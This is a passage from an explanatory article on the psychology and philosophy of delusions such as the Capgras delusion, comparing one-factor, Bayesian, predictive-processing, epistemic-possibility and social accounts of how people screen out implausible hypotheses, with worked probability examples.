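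Coltheart counts New Age beliefs as the second factor in these cases, and said in 2014 that people who hold them don't sound very healthy. Sullivan-Bissett replies that an unusual outlook is not an abnormality of reasoning, and that her account is simpler because it needs no second factor.

Sullivan-Bissett seems to be right about abduction, but her account is less secure when extended to other delusions. Someone who already thinks that aliens visit the Earth gives abduction a fairly high prior, and may be evaluating that hypothesis sensibly from an odd starting point. Capgras patients did not previously think that impostors were common. Sullivan-Bissett accepts this difference and claims only that the general pattern carries over, with ordinary thinking leading from a strange experience to a bizarre belief. The abduction case then shows only that this can happen, not that it does happen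 in the Capgras delusion. The social setting also differs, since the therapist supports the abduction story while almost everyone around a Capgras patient argues against the impostor belief.

### Conspiracy beliefs

Anna Ichino and Sullivan-Bissett make a similar comparison between delusions and conspiracy beliefs in *Conspiracy Beliefs and Monothematic Delusions*. Conspiracy beliefs can be as bizarre and as resistant to evidence as delusions, and they are common. Noordhof and Sullivan-Bissett cite a 2013 poll in which 63% of registered American voters accepted at least one. Psychologists mostly explain conspiracy beliefs by ordinary tendencies, such as seeing intentions behind accidents or expecting big events to have big causes, whereas delusion researchers more often look for an impairment.

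Ichino and Sullivan-Bissett argue that nothing justifies the difference. They would call a belief pathological only if it came from an abnormal malfunction in forming or evaluating beliefs, not from an everyday lapse such as miscounting. An abnormal experience does not meet that condition, because someone could have the Capgras experience and conclude "I am ill", and nobody would call that conclusion pathological.

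They also doubt that belief evaluation has failed. When doctors asked one Capgras patient how he would react if someone else told him his story, he said, "I would find it extremely hard to believe." He could evidently tell that the story was implausible. But this does not rule out a second impairment, because a person also has to reject a hypothesis for being implausible, and this patient did not.

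Unlike most people with delusions, conspiracy believers have others who share their beliefs. They typically start out distrusting the authorities, as others in their group do, and this distrust is sometimes justified. Ichino and Sullivan-Bissett suggest that the force of a delusional experience makes up for the missing social support, though they admit they cannot calculate the trade-off.

Nie draws the opposite lesson from everyday cases. A mother may insist that her son is innocent while knowing how much evidence there is against him. Nie thinks familiarity makes such beliefs seem easier to understand than they are, and that they too may require some abnormal factor. That may be right, but if a great many healthy people have the factor, it is not statistically abnormal.

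### Can anyone compare people with the same experience?

Noordhof and Sullivan-Bissett allow that two people with identical experiences may form different beliefs, so they don't claim that the experience is sufficient by itself. They predict that the difference will come from a trait that varies among healthy people, such as suspiciousness, whereas two-factor theorists expect to find an impairment.

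To test this, researchers would have to match people's experiences, which they have no good way to do. Nie notes that skin conductance doesn't reveal what the patient feels. The man might notice a lack of warmth, have a vague sense that something is odd about the woman, or have the direct impression that she is not his wife. In the last case, he would only have to believe what he seemed to see. Two patients with equally flat skin responses could have different experiences. Nie also objects that one-factor theorists have no neuropsychological evidence that delusional experiences are more profound than those of the comparison patients. Sullivan-Bissett prefers to appeal to normal variation in reasoning because that reply doesn't depend on such evidence, but it also leaves less to test.

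The closest thing to a matched comparison is *Clinical relevance of appraisals of persistent psychotic experiences*, a 2017 study. It gave three tasks designed to produce odd experiences to patients with psychosis, people who regularly had psychotic experiences but had never needed care, and people with no such experiences. The patients were more convinced by threatening explanations than the second group, which did not differ from the third. Since everyone did the same tasks, this looks like a difference in how the groups evaluated explanations. However, the patients also found the experiences more striking, so the tasks may have affected them more strongly, as Maher would have expected. The match is also imperfect outside the laboratory, since according to *Appraisals of psychotic experiences*, people who have never needed care have the same kinds of experience as patients but less often.

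Delusions that seem to involve no anomalous experience are also a problem for Maher's theory. In *Are Anomalous Perceptual Experiences Necessary For Delusions?*, Bell, Halligan and Ellis (2008) gave a questionnaire about unusual perceptions to 24 deluded patients who did not hallucinate and 337 people from the general population, mostly students. The patients averaged 6.0 and the general population group 7.3, which was not a significant difference. Deluded patients who did hallucinate averaged 11.4. A general questionnaire could easily miss something as specific as a lack of warmth towards one face, so the result counts against Maher's broader claims more than against his account of the Capgras delusion.

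Bell and colleagues also note that Maher kept widening his idea of an anomalous experience. By 1999 it included an impaired ability to calculate the probabilities of recurring events, which sounds like a fault in reasoning. Noordhof and Sullivan-Bissett do something similar when discussing erotomania, the belief that a particular person, often of high status, is secretly in love with the patient (one patient took certain cars' licence plates as messages of love). They suggest that "experience" might be extended to cover the output of a faulty system for detecting threats. If a fault in judging evidence can count as an experience, little difference remains between the one-factor and two-factor theories.

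### How strong is ordinary screening?

Even if one-factor theorists are wrong about the Capgras delusion, their examples are a reason to doubt that healthy people are good at rejecting implausible hypotheses. Most people reject the impostor hypothesis easily because nothing in their experience supports it, so we can infer little from this about what they would do if they had new evidence for it every day.

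Alien abduction beliefs give a rough idea of how well ordinary people screen out implausible hypotheses. If the surveyed students are typical, even the highest estimate implies that fewer than one in ten Americans who have had sleep paralysis with hallucinations believe that aliens took them. Most people therefore do not accept the abduction explanation, even after a frightening experience. But at least several thousand people with no known impairment do accept it, often after somebody else has encouraged it and helped them find support for it. In Nielsen's experiment, the experimenter had arranged the misleading evidence, and 26 of the 28 participants did not guess how. An AI system that screened hypotheses only as well as a healthy person does could therefore be vulnerable to someone who kept supplying it with evidence.

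## The view that rejection depends on how prior plausibility is weighed against fit

Most people who wake up paralysed and see figures in the room don't conclude that aliens took them, but some do, so screening out implausible hypotheses seems to be a matter of degree. Several researchers have proposed that people reject such a hypothesis when its low prior plausibility outweighs its good fit with the evidence, and that a delusion results when something disrupts this weighing.

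Stone and Young (1997), in *Delusions and Brain Injury*, described this balance without using probabilities. They thought a belief should account for what the person observes, which they called observational adequacy, and should also preserve as much as possible of what the person already believes. Usually one belief can do both. But if a man's wife's face no longer has emotional significance for him, the belief that she is a stranger accounts for what he observes, while the belief that she is his wife preserves nearly everything he believed before. Stone and Young proposed that a reasoning bias leads Capgras patients to give too much weight to the observation.

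In 2009 Aimola Davies and Davies suggested replacing observational adequacy with explanatory adequacy, a tendency to accept whatever hypothesis explains a striking piece of evidence. This fits the Capgras delusion better if patients are unaware of the missing response, since they would then have observed nothing odd.

Stone and Young did not think any general rule could settle how much weight to give prior plausibility and how much to give fit with the evidence. Bayes' theorem is such a rule, and later researchers have used it to work out how far a patient's reasoning departs from it.

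### The Capgras calculation

In their 2010 account, Coltheart and colleagues consider a man who no longer responds to his wife's face after a stroke. They give the hypothesis that she is a stranger a prior of 0.01, and the hypothesis that she is his wife a prior of 0.99. The missing response has a probability of 0.999 if she is a stranger and 0.001 if she is his wife. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives:

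stranger: 0.01 × 0.999 = 0.00999

wife: 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00099

The stranger hypothesis contributes 0.00999 of a total probability of 0.01098, so its posterior is 0.91. Coltheart and colleagues conclude that the man is rational to think his wife is a stranger, as Maher would have said.

On this account, the patient goes wrong later, when he keeps the belief despite the woman's engraved ring, her memories and his friends' testimony. Coltheart and colleagues conjecture that the four patients with ventromedial damage also took their spouses for strangers at first, but changed their minds because of such evidence. Capgras patients keep the belief because a second impairment stops them from taking in the new evidence.

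Someone who is convinced has some reason to be surprised by such evidence. Suppose the man is 99% sure that the woman is a stranger, and that his friends' testimony would have a probability of 0.01 if she were a stranger and 0.90 if she were his wife. Before hearing the testimony, he should give it a probability of just under 2%. But once his friends and doctors have testified, he should accept that they did. According to Coltheart and colleagues, the Capgras patient instead explains the evidence away, often by inventing physical differences between the woman and his wife.

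### McKay's three objections

In *Delusional Inference* (2012), McKay thinks the prior of 0.01 is astonishingly high. A man who meets his wife once a day and each time gives a one-in-a-hundred chance that she is an impostor should expect to meet an impostor more than three times a year. McKay lowers the prior to 0.00027, or about once in ten years, which is still unusual. With the same likelihoods, the posterior falls to 0.21, so the man should still believe that she is his wife.

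Coltheart and colleagues could reply that the missing response is even stronger evidence than they had assumed. But to offset a prior of one in a million, the likelihood ratio would have to be about a million. This would mean that a healthy man fails to respond to his wife less than once in a million meetings, and people are surely tired or distracted more often than that.

McKay's next objection concerns the ventromedial patients. Coltheart and colleagues admit that they know of no evidence that these patients ever took their spouses for strangers. McKay adds that the patient's response to his wife is still missing while friends and doctors argue with him. If its absence outweighed his wife's own insistence that she was his wife, it might outweigh their testimony too. With the likelihoods given above for the testimony, the outcome depends on how sure he already was. A man who was 91% sure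 that she was a stranger would drop to 10% and recover, while a man who was 99% sure would drop only to 52%.

McKay considers the order of the two faults the most serious problem. A man who could not revise his beliefs when given new evidence could not take the missing response into account, because that is new evidence too. So he would have to lose the response, conclude that his wife was a stranger, and then lose the ability to revise his beliefs before anyone talked him out of it. A single injury that caused both faults at once would not produce the delusion. McKay also points out that a patient who could not revise his beliefs should be unable to learn that the government or the weather had changed.

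Coltheart and colleagues can partly answer this last point, since they think the ability is weakened rather than lost. They could answer the objection about timing if the fault affected only outside evidence, such as testimony, and spared signals from the patient's own body. They distinguish the two sources but don't propose a fault specific to outside evidence. Instead, they say the patient rejects testimony because it conflicts with a hypothesis he is committed to.

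### A small bias with a large effect

McKay returns to Stone and Young's suggestion and proposes that the second factor is a bias towards explanatory adequacy. He represents it by a number x between −1 and 1. When x is positive, he replaces each prior P(H) in Bayes' theorem with

P(H) − x × (P(H) − 1/n)

where n is the number of hypotheses under consideration. This moves every prior towards 1/n, the value it would have if all the hypotheses were equally plausible. When x is 0, the person follows Bayes' theorem. As x approaches 1, the priors become equal and only fit matters. When x is negative, McKay adjusts the likelihoods in the same way, and as x approaches −1 the evidence stops making any difference. He calls this opposite bias doxastic conservatism.

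With two hypotheses, an x of 0.02 is enough to bring the delusion back:

| | 2010 account | Lower prior | Lower prior with bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior of the stranger hypothesis | 0.01 | 0.00027 | 0.00027 |
| Bias (x) | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Prior after the adjustment | 0.01 | 0.00027 | 0.0103 |
| Posterior of the stranger hypothesis | 0.91 | 0.21 | 0.91 |

Even a bias of 0.02 multiplies the prior by 38 here, and the effect is greater for less plausible hypotheses. If the prior were one in a million, an unbiased person would give the stranger hypothesis a final probability of about 0.001. A person with an x of 0.02 would give it 0.91, because the adjusted prior cannot fall below x/n, which is 0.01 here. McKay counts any probability above 0.5 as a belief, and with his prior of 0.00027, an x of only 0.0015 would be enough to pass that threshold.

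At this lower limit, a person treats unlikely and absurd hypotheses almost alike, which is a fairly exact sense in which someone can lose the ability to reject hypotheses for being implausible. Anyone promoting an explanation to such a person would have to make it fit the evidence but would hardly need to make it plausible.

The proposal also avoids McKay's three objections, because the prior can be realistic, the ventromedial patients need not ever have believed that their spouses were strangers, and the two faults can arise in either order or together.

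McKay leaves open whether the patient has the wrong priors or has the right ones but combines them wrongly with the evidence. *Cognitive maps and schizophrenia* (Nour, Liu and colleagues, 2024) raises a similar question about paranoia, which might come from a fault in weighing priors against likelihoods or from what a person already believes about how situations are structured when they enter a new one. The patient who said he would find his own story extremely hard to believe seems to have had a sensible prior and failed to apply it.

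He might also have failed to bring the relevant knowledge to mind. Coltheart and colleagues discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's point that almost anything a person knows could bear on how plausible a hypothesis is, yet nobody has time to search their whole memory. Somehow people usually find the part that matters. Coltheart and colleagues suggest that Capgras patients do this badly, and hope that a Bayesian account will show Fodor was too pessimistic about explaining it. But Bayes' theorem takes the prior as given, so it does not explain how anyone finds the knowledge a good prior depends on.

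### Adding the hypothesis that the brain is faulty

These calculations leave out the explanation a healthy person would probably prefer, that the woman is his wife and something is wrong with his own reactions. The following calculation includes it, with new numbers invented for illustration. This "my brain is faulty" hypothesis has a prior of 0.002 and fits the missing response as well as the stranger hypothesis does. The last column applies McKay's bias.

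| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Posterior | Posterior with x = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is a stranger | 0.00027 | 0.999 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| She is my wife and my brain is faulty | 0.002 | 0.999 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| She is my wife and nothing has changed | 0.99773 | 0.001 | 0.31 | 0.06 |

Without the bias, the stranger hypothesis falls from 0.21 to about 0.08. With the bias it rises to 0.42, but the man still thinks it more likely that his brain is faulty. Strengthening the bias until x is 1 would only make the two hypotheses tie at just under 0.5 each. Giving too much weight to fit cannot make someone prefer the stranger hypothesis to one that fits equally well and was more plausible to begin with.

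McKay could reply that a likelihood of 0.999 is too high. It assumes that the patient is thinking of a specific fault that abolishes the response to familiar faces, and few people have heard of one. To most people, "my brain is faulty" is a vague idea that might equally well predict headaches or a weak arm. If its likelihood is only 0.1, the probability of the stranger hypothesis is 0.18 without the bias and 0.79 with it, so the bias again produces the delusion. This reply seems reasonable for someone who has had a stroke without knowing it. It is less convincing for DS, who had spent three weeks in a coma and had good reason to suspect a brain fault. Alternatively, the patient may never think of the brain-fault hypothesis at all, which a theory about weighing hypotheses cannot explain.

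### Why the belief would last

McKay's bias better explains why someone adopts a delusion than why he keeps it. A person who gives too much weight to fit should be swayed by the engraved ring and the friends' testimony, which fit the wife hypothesis much better than the stranger hypothesis. A man with an x of 0.02 who was 91% sure that his wife was a stranger would be only about 9% sure after hearing the testimony, given the same likelihoods as before.

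He could save the belief by adding to the story, as DS did. Suppose, again as an illustration, that he starts with a probability of one in 100,000 that a stranger has studied his wife and fooled all her friends. This hypothesis would explain both the testimony and the missing response. After considering them, an unbiased man would give it a probability of about 1%. A man with an x of 0.02 would give it 86%, because the bias makes him largely ignore how much less probable the added details make the story. *Prediction error, ketamine and psychosis* gives a similar example, in which relatives greet a patient's wife warmly and he might say that of course they hug her, because they're in on it.

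A bias towards fit explains less well why some patients insist that they can move a paralysed arm, a delusion that Coltheart's group attribute to the same second factor. This belief has a very high prior but fits badly with the sight of an arm lying still, so someone biased towards fit should give it up sooner than other people. These patients look more like examples of doxastic conservatism, so the failure to revise beliefs that Coltheart and colleagues proposed in 2010 describes them better. If McKay is right about the Capgras delusion, the second factor is probably not the same in every delusion.

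### Prediction error at every level

Other researchers have looked for a mechanism in the brain that sets the weights. In 2007 Corlett, Honey and Fletcher proposed that delusions begin with a disturbance of prediction error. They suggested that in early psychosis, error signals are too strong or arise when nothing surprising has happened. The person has a compelling sense that the world has changed and learns connections between unrelated things. These new beliefs then direct the person's attention to things that seem to confirm them.

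Their updated theory in *Prediction error, ketamine and psychosis* also considers how much weight an error deserves. An apple tree without apples contradicts the expectation that apple trees bear apples, but nobody should revise that expectation in winter. The weight depends on precision, which is the inverse of variance and so measures how reliable a signal is. In the simplest case, where the uncertainty about some quantity follows a bell curve, the rule is

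new estimate = old estimate + K × prediction error

where K is the precision of the evidence divided by the combined precision of the evidence and the expectation. Suppose someone expects a room to be at 20 degrees and a thermometer shows 26. If the expectation and the thermometer are equally precise, K is 1/2 and the new estimate is 23. If the thermometer is three times as precise, K is 3/4 and the new estimate is 24.5. Someone who overestimates the precision of the evidence will therefore change their mind too much, and someone who underestimates it will change it too little.

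On the predictive-processing view, the brain weighs prior expectations against evidence at every level, from raw sensation at the lowest to who people are and what they intend at the highest. Each level sends its expectations to the level below and receives prediction errors in return. Perceptions and beliefs are then both inferences, made in the same way at different levels. A disturbance at a low level could make a familiar face seem strange, while one at a higher level could lead someone to accept an explanation they would normally reject.

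People who revise their beliefs too readily would be expected to give up a delusion as easily as they formed it. Corlett and colleagues acknowledge that their 2007 theory did not explain why delusions last, and they now offer two tentative explanations. One is that recalling a belief makes the memory of it temporarily open to change, and that an abnormal error signal at that moment strengthens the memory. If so, arguing with patients may entrench their delusions. In support, they report that memories recalled under ketamine, a drug that disrupts these signals, became stronger in people and in rodents.

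Their other explanation is that the brain also tracks how variable its errors are. If large errors keep occurring whatever the person believes, the brain learns less from each one, and a belief formed early on then goes unchallenged. McKay objected that it would be too much of a coincidence for a patient to first respond to new evidence and soon afterwards stop responding to it, but on this account one disorder would produce both stages in that order. However, many patients continue to learn about other things, so the reduction in learning would have to be confined to some topics.

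Corlett and colleagues extend the theory to hallucinations, which they attribute to the opposite imbalance. When sensory signals are noisy, the brain may rely so heavily on its expectations that the person hears or sees what they expected. Many patients have both delusions and hallucinations, so the theory has to allow evidence to count too much at one level and expectations to count too much at another. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute unless researchers can measure the balance separately at each level.

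### Counting the same evidence twice

*Perceptual multistability* (Safavi, Rolland and colleagues, 2025) describes a theory called circular inference. When the levels of a system send signals both up and down, a signal may return to the level it came from, and the theory holds that the brain treats this echo as new information. The brain may then count sensory evidence, expectations, or both more than once, which makes the person too confident. In a similar way, we may trust a rumour too much if we hear it from two friends and don't realise that one of them got it from the other.

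Double counting produces a delusion in the Capgras calculation without any bias against priors. If the man counts the missing response twice, he multiplies the odds that his wife is a stranger by 999 twice, which raises McKay's prior of 0.00027 to a posterior of 0.996. Counting expectations twice could explain why the belief lasts. A man who is 91% sure that his wife is a stranger and treats his own conviction as further evidence becomes 99% sure. His friends' testimony then lowers his confidence only to 53%, when it should have lowered it to 10%.

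But double counting does not favor the stranger hypothesis over a rival that fits the evidence equally well. If we include "my brain is faulty" with the prior and likelihood in the table above, counting the missing response twice gives the stranger hypothesis a probability of 0.12 and the faulty brain 0.88. Safavi and colleagues are also mainly concerned with how people see ambiguous figures, such as a line drawing of a cube that seems to face first one way and then the other. Seeing such a figure differs considerably from holding a belief and defending it for years, as a patient does.

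### A rival theory or another level of description?

Corlett and colleagues say they are working at a different level from two-factor theorists, who describe which abilities are impaired but not the mechanism. The abnormal experience could be a disturbance low in the hierarchy, and the failure of belief evaluation one higher up. Bortolotti and Miyazono also think the two approaches can be combined. McKay combines them by suggesting that the missing response generates a prediction error and that the second factor is an excess of error signal, which amplifies it. In his view, this excess makes patients give too much weight to fit. He speculates that too little signal would produce doxastic conservatism, and perhaps symptoms such as catatonia.

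One disagreement remains, because Corlett and colleagues think that a large enough disturbance at either level could cause a delusion by itself. McKay recognizes that his own proposal implies this too. If both faults work by making the data more striking, enough of either should cause a delusion. He suggests that in people who have the anomalous data but no delusion, the data may not be striking enough. Maher said much the same about these people, so McKay's version of the two-factor theory gives up much of its main argument against one-factor theories.

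McKay still distinguishes perception from belief. Two lines can keep looking unequal to someone who has measured them and found them the same length. If perceiving were the same as believing, we would have to call that person deluded.

Gershman (2019), in *The Generative Adversarial Brain*, doubts that noisy prediction errors could cause a delusion by themselves. The noise would have to be very large to convince someone that an impostor had replaced a relative, and more noise overall should produce all kinds of strange experiences, not one specific delusion. Gershman cites studies of perception that found no more internal noise in people with schizophrenia than in healthy people. Some studies have found more noise in autistic people, but autism is not reliably associated with delusions. These objections apply mainly to the idea that the signal is noisy everywhere. Corlett and colleagues now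 allow a disturbance to affect some levels or senses more than others. This could explain a narrower delusion, but they would need to explain why some are affected more.

In his own model, Gershman also attributes delusions to two faults. He borrows from a machine learning method in which one network, the generator, produces imitations of real data and another, the discriminator, learns to tell the imitations from the real data. He suggests that in a delusional patient, a faulty generator produces abnormal content and a faulty discriminator accepts it as real.

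A person who had the Capgras delusion but responded normally to familiar faces would be a better test than any of these general arguments. Corlett and two colleagues reported in 2010 that ketamine had induced Capgras syndrome in a healthy person. This case doesn't establish that a single disturbance is enough to cause the delusion, because ketamine acts throughout the brain and could have both suppressed the response to faces and weakened belief evaluation.

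## The view that implausible hypotheses are excluded before they are weighed

McKay disagrees with Coltheart's group about how low a prior the stranger hypothesis should have, but both treat it as a candidate explanation. In *Bayesian Models, Delusional Beliefs, and Epistemic Possibilities*, the philosopher Matthew Parrott (2016) asks how it becomes a candidate. He thinks most people would never consider the possibility of an impostor, however odd their wife seemed to them. If he is right, the patient's thinking is already unusual before the patient weighs any hypotheses.

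### What might be true, given what people know

Something is epistemically possible if it is compatible with what people know. In Parrott's example, a man knows that his wife was at work an hour ago. Given what he knows, she might be at home by now, but she can't be in China, even though that is logically possible.

Parrott claims that people with the Capgras delusion treat more things as epistemically possible than other people do. A husband ordinarily knows that the woman in front of him is the person he married, and that she went on holiday with him last year. Neither can be true if she is an impostor, so he has no reason to consider the idea.

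Parrott, like several other philosophers, thinks that what is possible depends on what a group knows. If someone says that Peter might be in Paris, and a friend answers that Peter stayed in Britain, the speaker normally takes the claim back. In the same way, the patient's friends and doctors know that this is the woman they met last week, and their knowledge rules out the impostor for him too, even if he no longer knows this himself.

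This also gives Parrott a reason to exempt shared beliefs from the definition of delusion. He discusses a community in the Sudan whose members believe that trees record conversations. The belief fits what the community knows, so its members are not delusional. If one of them learned some biology, the others would be mistaken about what is possible, but Parrott would call them delusional only if they kept the belief despite persistent evidence. By the same standard, he accepts that a graduate student who can't be talked out of thinking himself superior to the other students may be delusional, which extends the word well beyond its usual meaning.

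On the view Parrott prefers, whatever we know has a probability of 1 and whatever conflicts with it has a probability of 0. So "impossible" here means more than "very improbable", although a Bayesian might equate the two. A lottery ticket with one chance in ten million might still win, because nobody knows that it will lose. No evidence can raise a prior of zero, whereas strong enough evidence can overcome any low prior above zero.

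Some philosophers think people can know things they are less than certain of. If a man knows that the woman is his wife and gives this a probability of 0.9, he can give the impostor hypothesis up to 0.1 without contradicting himself. His mistake would be to give it more. On this looser view, Parrott's proposal comes close to McKay's suggestion that the patient may have the wrong priors. Parrott's stronger point is that a Bayesian model can include an abnormal prior without explaining it.

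Parrott also imagines a woman who worries every morning that her husband might be a duplicate, though she admits this has never happened. She doesn't believe the impostor hypothesis, but he thinks we would still find her way of thinking delusional.

Parrott suggests two possible reasons why patients consider implausible hypotheses. Poor working memory might stop them from using what they know to narrow down the possibilities, or excess dopamine might make passing thoughts seem important. Two-factor theorists reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *A reply to Phil on explaining delusions* (2014), a blog post answering Corlett. They argue that the system that generates hypotheses must be intact in these patients, since otherwise the delusional hypothesis would not occur to them.

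### Why this belief, and where did it come from?

In *Delusional Predictions and Explanations* (2019), Parrott objects that predictive processing theories, in which prediction errors drive changes of belief, explain why a patient gives up the obvious belief but not why he adopts the delusional one. Suppose a man who always spends his summers in Spain goes to Greece instead, and says that Spain has become too expensive. That explains why he didn't go to Spain, but not why he chose Greece over going to Italy or staying at home. Likewise, a strong error signal might make a man stop believing that the woman he sees is his wife. He could then suspend judgment, or decide that she has changed her appearance or that he has had a brain injury.

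The other objection concerns how the impostor hypothesis became a candidate. Cordelia Fine and colleagues had called delusional explanations "nonstarters", meaning that they are too far-fetched to count as explanations. Parrott argues that the brain could not give every possible hypothesis some probability, because the computation would be unmanageable and there is no definite set of all possible hypotheses. Each new concept brings new hypotheses with it. So something must produce a limited list of hypotheses, and in delusions that list is odd.

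Parrott describes three ways an implausible hypothesis might get onto the list of candidates. A filter that normally removes hypotheses conflicting with background knowledge might fail. The patient might stop generating hypotheses too early and have to invent new ones when the few ordinary ones prove inadequate. Or a very strong error signal might clear the whole list, so that whatever came to mind next would be added. He admits that none of these explains how anyone thinks of an impostor in the first place.

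Bongiorno (2020) answers both objections in *Strange Beliefs*, in a chapter written with Corlett, and the two later published their replies as *Delusions and the Predictive Mind* (2024). They argue that suspending judgment would leave the error unexplained, whereas even a false belief can resolve it. They also argue that people often drop a belief by accepting its negation. Someone who rejects "that is my wife" may come to believe "that is not my wife", which is already the delusion. This explains the bare misidentification well, but not the further belief that a lookalike has taken her place.

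Bongiorno's best reply is probably the suggestion that the more sensible explanations may be unavailable to the patient. Daniel Freeman and colleagues asked 100 people with delusions whether anything else could explain the experiences behind their delusions, and three-quarters could offer no alternative. Some alternatives, such as having brain damage, may be too unwelcome to consider. Others may be too general to explain a missing response to one particular face. The brain-fault hypothesis could have a low likelihood in the Capgras calculation for the same reason.

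Bongiorno explains the origin of strange hypotheses by distinguishing those a person could represent from those the person is currently considering. An unexplained experience may prompt the person to consider more of the hypotheses they could already represent. It may also overturn a general assumption that had ruled others out. For example, someone who stops assuming that all his thoughts are his own can consider that somebody else put some of them there. Other ideas come from the surrounding culture. Betty and Barney Hill told the first well-known alien abduction story in 1964, shortly after a television show had featured aliens like the ones they described. Culture can explain where a hypothesis comes from, but a great many people saw that show, and Parrott's harder question is why some people take such a hypothesis seriously.

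### Detecting that an idea is bizarre

In *Delusional Beliefs, Two-Factor Theories, and Bizarreness*, Nie (2016) agrees with Parrott that people normally refuse to consider some ideas, but thinks bizarreness also matters later, when they adopt a belief and when they keep it. Nie thinks we need to explain why a bizarre thought doesn't make the patient wary. Nie doesn't regard having the thought as a symptom, since that would make anyone with an original idea ill.

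Suppose the laziest student in a class announces that he has won first prize in an exam. His classmates wouldn't consider believing him. Then one of them, John, hears that the student works hard at home, so the claim no longer conflicts with what John knows. Nie thinks John should still be surprised and examine the claim more carefully than usual, and should drop it at once if the story about working at home turns out to be false.

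Nie therefore proposes that belief evaluation includes a function that detects bizarreness. A monitoring system that Turner and Coltheart proposed in 2010 could do part of this, with an unconscious check that tags suspect thoughts and a conscious one that examines them. A low prior is a number in the calculation that a good enough fit to the evidence can cancel, whereas a tag makes the person stop and check. Someone with the bias towards explanatory adequacy that McKay describes might favour the stranger hypothesis, but the tag would make him doubt it and look again. The sense of strangeness can also remain after the calculation. Few people find quantum mechanics natural, for example, even though the evidence for it is overwhelming.

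Nie admits that the detector and the prior may not be fully separate. If both rely on the same background knowledge, a fault that makes someone neglect the prior might also disable the detector. The Capgras patient who said he would find his own story extremely hard to believe is another difficulty. Either the tag appeared only when somebody prompted him, or it was there all along and he failed to act on it.

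### Scoring everything or scoring a short list

Suppose a man who lives alone finds food missing six mornings in a row. He may have eaten it and forgotten, a friend with a key may sometimes take some, or a stranger may be living in his attic. One reasoner scores all three hypotheses, while another leaves out the stranger as too far-fetched. The numbers below are invented, and each night counts as separate evidence.

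| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of missing food on any one night | Posterior, all three scored | Posterior, short list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He ate it and forgot | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| A friend sometimes takes it | 0.0999 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.88 |
| A stranger lives in the attic | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.93 | Not considered |

If there is a stranger, the reasoner who scores every hypothesis works this out within a week, despite starting with a prior of one in 10,000 for it. The reasoner with the short list becomes 88% sure that the friend is to blame, and more nights of missing food will make him surer. His confidence is high partly because his list is short. Parrott points out that, in general, a hypothesis gets a larger share of the probability among 10 candidates than among 20.

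Suppose the friend has started coming every night. The evidence is the same, but this time the reasoner with the short list reaches the right answer, while the other is 93% sure that a stranger is living in the attic. He could have avoided this by also scoring the hypothesis that the friend comes every night. If its prior were one in 1,000 and it fitted the evidence equally well, it would be ten times as probable as the stranger hypothesis. But then he should also score sleepwalking, raccoons and a neighbour with a copied key. Twenty possible causes, each either present or absent, make more than a million combinations. Scoring every hypothesis on a list protects a reasoner only if the list is complete, and Parrott argues that no list can be complete.

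A short list of hypotheses is safer if the reasoner notices when all of them fit the evidence badly. Even under the friend hypothesis, the probability of six such nights in a row is only about one in 60,000, which is a good reason to look for other explanations. The reasoner would then eventually think of the stranger. However, Parrott thinks this is also when a person can start to consider a delusional hypothesis, because the ordinary candidates have failed and the person must think of something new. Nie's detector would be most useful at that point. It would let the man consider the stranger hypothesis but prompt him to check the attic before believing it.

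### Never considered, or rejected quickly?

If a healthy person doesn't believe that an impostor has replaced his wife, we can't tell from this whether he rejected the idea instantly or never had it. Bonawitz and Griffiths (2010), in *Deconfounding Hypothesis Generation and Evaluation in Bayesian Models*, studied this problem in learners who think of a few hypotheses and then apply Bayes' theorem to them. They showed mathematically that analyzing only what such learners ought to conclude would confuse generating hypotheses with evaluating them, and they used an experiment on causal learning to separate the two.

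One test is to suggest the missing hypothesis to the patient, who should take some notice if they had never thought of it but not if they had already rejected it. Relatives and doctors have in effect done this with many Capgras patients, who keep the delusion anyway. So even if the better explanation was missing at first, its absence can't be the whole reason the belief lasts. Freeman's result is also hard to interpret, because his patients were already deluded when he asked them. They may have thought of other explanations earlier and dismissed them.

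Some evidence suggests that healthy people leave possibilities out of consideration. *Morality constrains the default representation of what is possible* describes three studies that distinguish what people treat as possible by default from what they conclude when they reason about it. By default, adults often treated immoral acts as impossible. *How we know what not to think* (Phillips, Morris and Cushman, 2019) reviews related work and reports that the actions people consider by default are both likely and generally valuable. But these results concern actions rather than explanations. It makes sense to ignore a bad action when deciding what to do, whereas an unpleasant explanation may well be true.

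Nielsen's experiment with the artificial hand is evidence against this view. The healthy participants readily offered strange explanations, so a strange experience may be enough to make people consider strange hypotheses. Parrott could answer that nothing the participants knew ruled out their explanations as firmly as a man's knowledge of his wife rules out the idea that she is an impostor.

Another possibility is that healthy people consider the impostor hypothesis unconsciously, in a face-recognition system that cannot access most of what they know. Parrott replies that such a system would still have the memories needed to recognise a familiar person, and so could rule the hypothesis out. Bongiorno and Parrott, in *Delusions and Empiricism*, also describe a "Spinozan" view, on which people believe any proposition they entertain and can reject it only afterwards. On that view, a healthy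 person who considered the impostor hypothesis would briefly believe it, and could avoid this only by never considering it.

Parrott says that an experiment could refute his account. If he is right, Capgras patients should judge more things to be possible than other people do, though he leaves open whether this would hold only for the theme of the delusion. If it held generally, patients who had a new anomalous experience should tend to form a new delusion. Researchers could also ask people who lack the normal response to familiar faces, but have no delusion, whether the idea of an impostor has ever occurred to them. If many said they had thought of it and dismissed it, this would favour the two-factor theorists. If none had ever thought of it, that would favour Parrott, although they might have rejected the idea too quickly to notice.

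## The view that people screen claims by their source and with other people's help

A man who suspects that an impostor has replaced his wife can ask other people, and most Capgras patients are told repeatedly that no one has been replaced, whether they ask or not. Most theories of delusion treat what other people say as one more piece of evidence for the patient to weigh. Bell, Raihani and Wilkinson (2021) argue in *Derationalizing Delusions* that this neglects the social side of belief, and that researchers have spent too much time looking for faults in general reasoning and too little studying how people influence one another.

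### Strange beliefs among healthy people

Bell and colleagues begin by noting that researchers looking for faults in the reasoning of people with delusions have found little. Most people with delusions reach ordinary conclusions about other subjects, and most people with severe cognitive difficulties after a brain injury do not become delusional. People with delusions do differ from others on some reasoning tests, but the differences are modest considering how far a belief such as "I am dead" departs from reality.

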